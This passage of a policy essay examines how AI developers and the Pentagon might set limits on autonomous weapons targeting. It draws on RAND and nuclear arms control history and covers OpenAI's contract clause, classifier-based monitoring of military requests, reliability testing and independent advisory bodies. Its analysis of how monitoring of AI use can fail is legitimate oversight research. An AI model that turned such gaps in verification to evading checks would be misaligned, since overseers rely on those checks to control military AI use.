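RAND did not sell bombers, so it could recommend that the Air Force protect the ones it already had instead of buying more. A developer that concludes its models should not choose targets is turning down business that a competitor may take.

In the Pentagon's contest for software to run autonomous drones, for example, xAI was the only frontier developer to bid for the full task, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions and kept out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection, but its restraint did not limit the drones themselves.

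A customer with several suppliers can also replace one that insists on a limit. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in May that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude on classified networks. In 1962, by contrast, Franklin Collbohm could threaten to shut RAND down because the Air Force had no substitute. A customer who dislikes a limit that all its suppliers share needs only one of them to give way. If the four developers that received awards in July 2025 each had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the same limit, and each decided independently, the chance that all four kept it would be only 41 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented and the companies watch one another closely, so the calculation is only illustrative.

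The appeals court's ruling may make holding out even harder. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a national security threat.

Anthropic held to its limits and lost the Pentagon's business for it, so commercial interest cannot explain everything a developer does. A reputation for caution may help a company recruit staff and win other customers, but it would be strange to call losing the Pentagon's business a sales strategy. The episode shows that a developer can be sincere, but not that its sincerity changes military practice.

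Matias, who studies technology's effects on society, worries about a less visible kind of influence, in which insiders define a word and then use it to steer policy. He draws this lesson from Wilson's history of arms control, and suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now work as "stability" once did. He wants people outside the industry to evaluate AI, in secure jobs like those of food and drug inspectors. He admits that he is also arguing for funding for independent researchers like himself.

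Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, state the suspicion in technical terms. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal study of risk. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, while society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks of everyday life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people.

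Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have blurred these questions by changing the meaning of established terms. In older industries, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, and someone else has already defined "safe enough". They object that Google DeepMind's framework also uses safety cases to set that standard. They also object to how AI developers use "red-teaming". In computer security, it means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds, but AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A model could do well in such a test and still be unfit to pick targets. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular design and would learn little from a test of aircraft in general.

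Their point about testing for a particular use is persuasive, but their history is too favorable to the nuclear age. Public bodies debated acceptable risks from power stations, but SAC's planners decided in secret how certain they wanted to be of destroying each target, and their plan would have killed more than 100 million people. McNamara's Pentagon set its level of assured destruction largely at the point where extra warheads would add little damage. Civilian analysts therefore helped set thresholds as well as measure risks, although those in the Pentagon at least worked for an official the president could dismiss.

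Neuberger wants the developers close to the armed forces, while Khlaaf and Myers West think that closeness has already corrupted the measurements, but both sides agree that a company should not choose the acceptable risk. With its limit on autonomous weapons, Anthropic comes close to making that choice. It objected that present models were not reliable enough, which implies that it would judge when they were.

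### How far AI differs from the bomb

More than 60 specialists met at a roundtable in February 2026 to consider what the nuclear age could teach about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records three relevant differences between the two technologies. First, private companies are developing AI, mostly for commercial reasons, whereas governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons. Second, the effects of a nuclear explosion are well understood, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military life. Third, no international system governs AI.

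The first difference weakens the comparison most. Once RAND had persuaded the Air Force, the Air Force could move its own bombers. Iskander Rehman, who did research at RAND for an essay published by West Point's Modern War Institute, observes that deterrence theory developed slowly while states kept tight control of arsenals that others could count. Nobody can count AI this way, and a government that wants to change a model must deal with the company that owns it. That ownership gives developers more power than RAND had, but also gives the government a reason to treat them as rivals for control.

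Officials who cannot judge a danger for themselves may rely more on people who claim to understand it, and are less likely to find out if those people are wrong. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist who wrote a background paper for the roundtable, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", a single event that makes its power obvious to everyone. Its effects may instead spread over years, as those of electricity did. Brodie dropped his work on sea power within days of Hiroshima, but military planners may adapt to AI gradually, through successive procurement contracts.

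The absence of an international system for AI is less of a difference from the nuclear case than it seems. The roundtable report mentions the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but that convention leaves out national defence, so the claim that no system exists is roughly right for military uses. It was also roughly right for nuclear weapons in 1958. The United Nations talks had produced nothing, and no treaty limited either side's weapons when the strategists began to write about arms control. The strategists' ideas became useful partly because diplomats had nothing else that worked.

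### A limit on autonomous targeting

Suppose a developer proposes that a person must approve any target its model chooses before a weapon attacks it. Supporters and opponents of partnership would predict different outcomes for this proposal.

The drafters must first decide what approval means. If the model ranks 40 possible targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve the top 20, he can spend thirty seconds on each and still satisfy a literal reading of the rule. The developer's engineers could improve the draft because they know how models mislead people. They might require the officer to see the evidence before the ranking, so that the model's answer does not sway him. A critic would object that the draft does not treat the ranking as targeting, even though it largely determines which targets are chosen, and that a developer that sells ranking software has little reason to call it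 targeting.

The drafters could set a standard of reliability instead. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate was below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000. These figures assume that each trial is independent and resembles real combat, which is hard to arrange, and testers would have to start again if a new version of the model behaved differently. The developer can help run the tests, but whether to accept one wrong target in a hundred or one in ten thousand is the kind of question that Starr kept away from engineers.

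The next stage is the contract. OpenAI has published a clause saying that the Pentagon will not use its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause forbids only what another rule already restricts. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes OpenAI's claim that its contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing. If the paper is right, the Pentagon could loosen the contractual limit by loosening its own policy. Warren pointed out that no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons and asked Hegseth whether he planned to change the Pentagon's directive on them. Neuberger adds that military doctrine does not require a person to approve each attack, although military culture strongly favours it.

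The clause fits a partnership supporter's view of how the arrangement should work, with the company bringing its knowledge and the government keeping the decision. It also fits a critic's view that the company can now advertise a limit that its customer controls.

Someone must then check what the armed forces do. OpenAI says that its cloud-only arrangement and its classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Suppose that 100 of every million requests break the rule, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch 95 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms. Somebody with a security clearance must read all 10,094 flagged requests to find the 95 violations. That reader will see only what the officer typed and what the model replied, which doesn't show whether anyone at the command post thought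 about the target before the weapon was fired.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier task in this respect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no comparable measurement and that AI researchers should therefore help lead the development of methods for arms control. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's contract is the rule that its models stay off equipment in the field, since it is easier to check where a model is than what it has done. But that rule covers only OpenAI's models. Biddle cites an August *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones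 that run other machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

Finally, a developer that finds a violation must be able to act on it. The appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude through training as part of the risk to the Pentagon, and held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reasoning, a developer appears more dangerous as a supplier the better it can enforce a limit against the Pentagon's wishes.

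The comparison with weapon locks fails for the same reason. Sandia designed the locks, but Kennedy ordered them and the government kept the codes. The locks helped the president restrain officers and allies, whereas a limit enforced by a developer would let a company restrain the president's own administration. People could object to that without being hostile to safeguards. A limit on targeting is more likely to succeed if the Pentagon or Congress adopts it and uses the developer's technology to enforce it, as the government did with the locks.

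### Other ways to supply advice

If the government is to write the rule, it needs advice from people who understand the models and do not profit from selling them. The arrangement closest to RAND is a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation manages under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor. RAND still runs one for the Air Force. Procurement rules give these centres unusual access to government and company data, require them to avoid conflicts of interest, and stop them from competing with ordinary contractors for most work. A centre for military AI would restore the separation that RAND gained in 1948. However, it would struggle to match the developers' pay, and because it would be studying models it had not built, the companies would need to let its staff examine them closely.

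Seconded staff would bring that knowledge with them. An engineer might take two years' leave from a developer to work for the officials who write the rules. She would have access to secrets and a chance to win allies, but she could publish very little during that time. If she kept shares in the company or expected to return to it, her advice would also carry some of the conflict of interest that the arrangement is meant to avoid. The OpenAI engineers who may work inside combatant commands differ from seconded staff because their job is to make their employer's product work.

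A government testing institute would fit Starr's division of labour, because it could measure how a system performs and leave ministers or legislators to decide whether that is good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models. The specialists at the February roundtable wanted separate tests for AI in nuclear systems, partly because a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at another. They also wanted to test the operator and the model together. Khlaaf and Myers West would not consider such an institute sufficient by itself, and they criticise the British one for measuring general capabilities instead of fitness for a particular job.

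The conditions taken from the nuclear cases apply to these arrangements as follows:

| Arrangement | Does the advice suit the sponsor? | Secrets | Publication | Allies in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under contract | Usually, unless it restricts use | Knows the model, but little about its use | Free on models, restricted on contracts | Few so far |
| Federally funded research centre | Sponsor helps choose the studies and may dislike the results | Good, if companies open their models | Partial, after the sponsor's review | Possible, but not built in |
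| Seconded staff | Usually, since officials asked for them | Good on both sides | Very little while serving | Best chance |
| Government testing institute | More useful to Congress and the president than to commanders | Good, if the Pentagon and companies cooperate | Methods and unclassified results | Depends on its place in government |

Rehman discusses a different bargain, in which the government would get earlier access to frontier models and a better understanding of how they work. In return, the companies would receive intelligence about foreign threats, computing resources or federal land with enough power for their data centres. This would considerably improve each side's access to the other's secrets. It would also give the developers more to lose by offending the government, and officials more reason to protect the companies they had come to depend on.

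Putting independent testers inside the Pentagon would bring them closer to the decisions but would not protect them from the people they might embarrass. In 1983 Congress created an office there to judge whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half.
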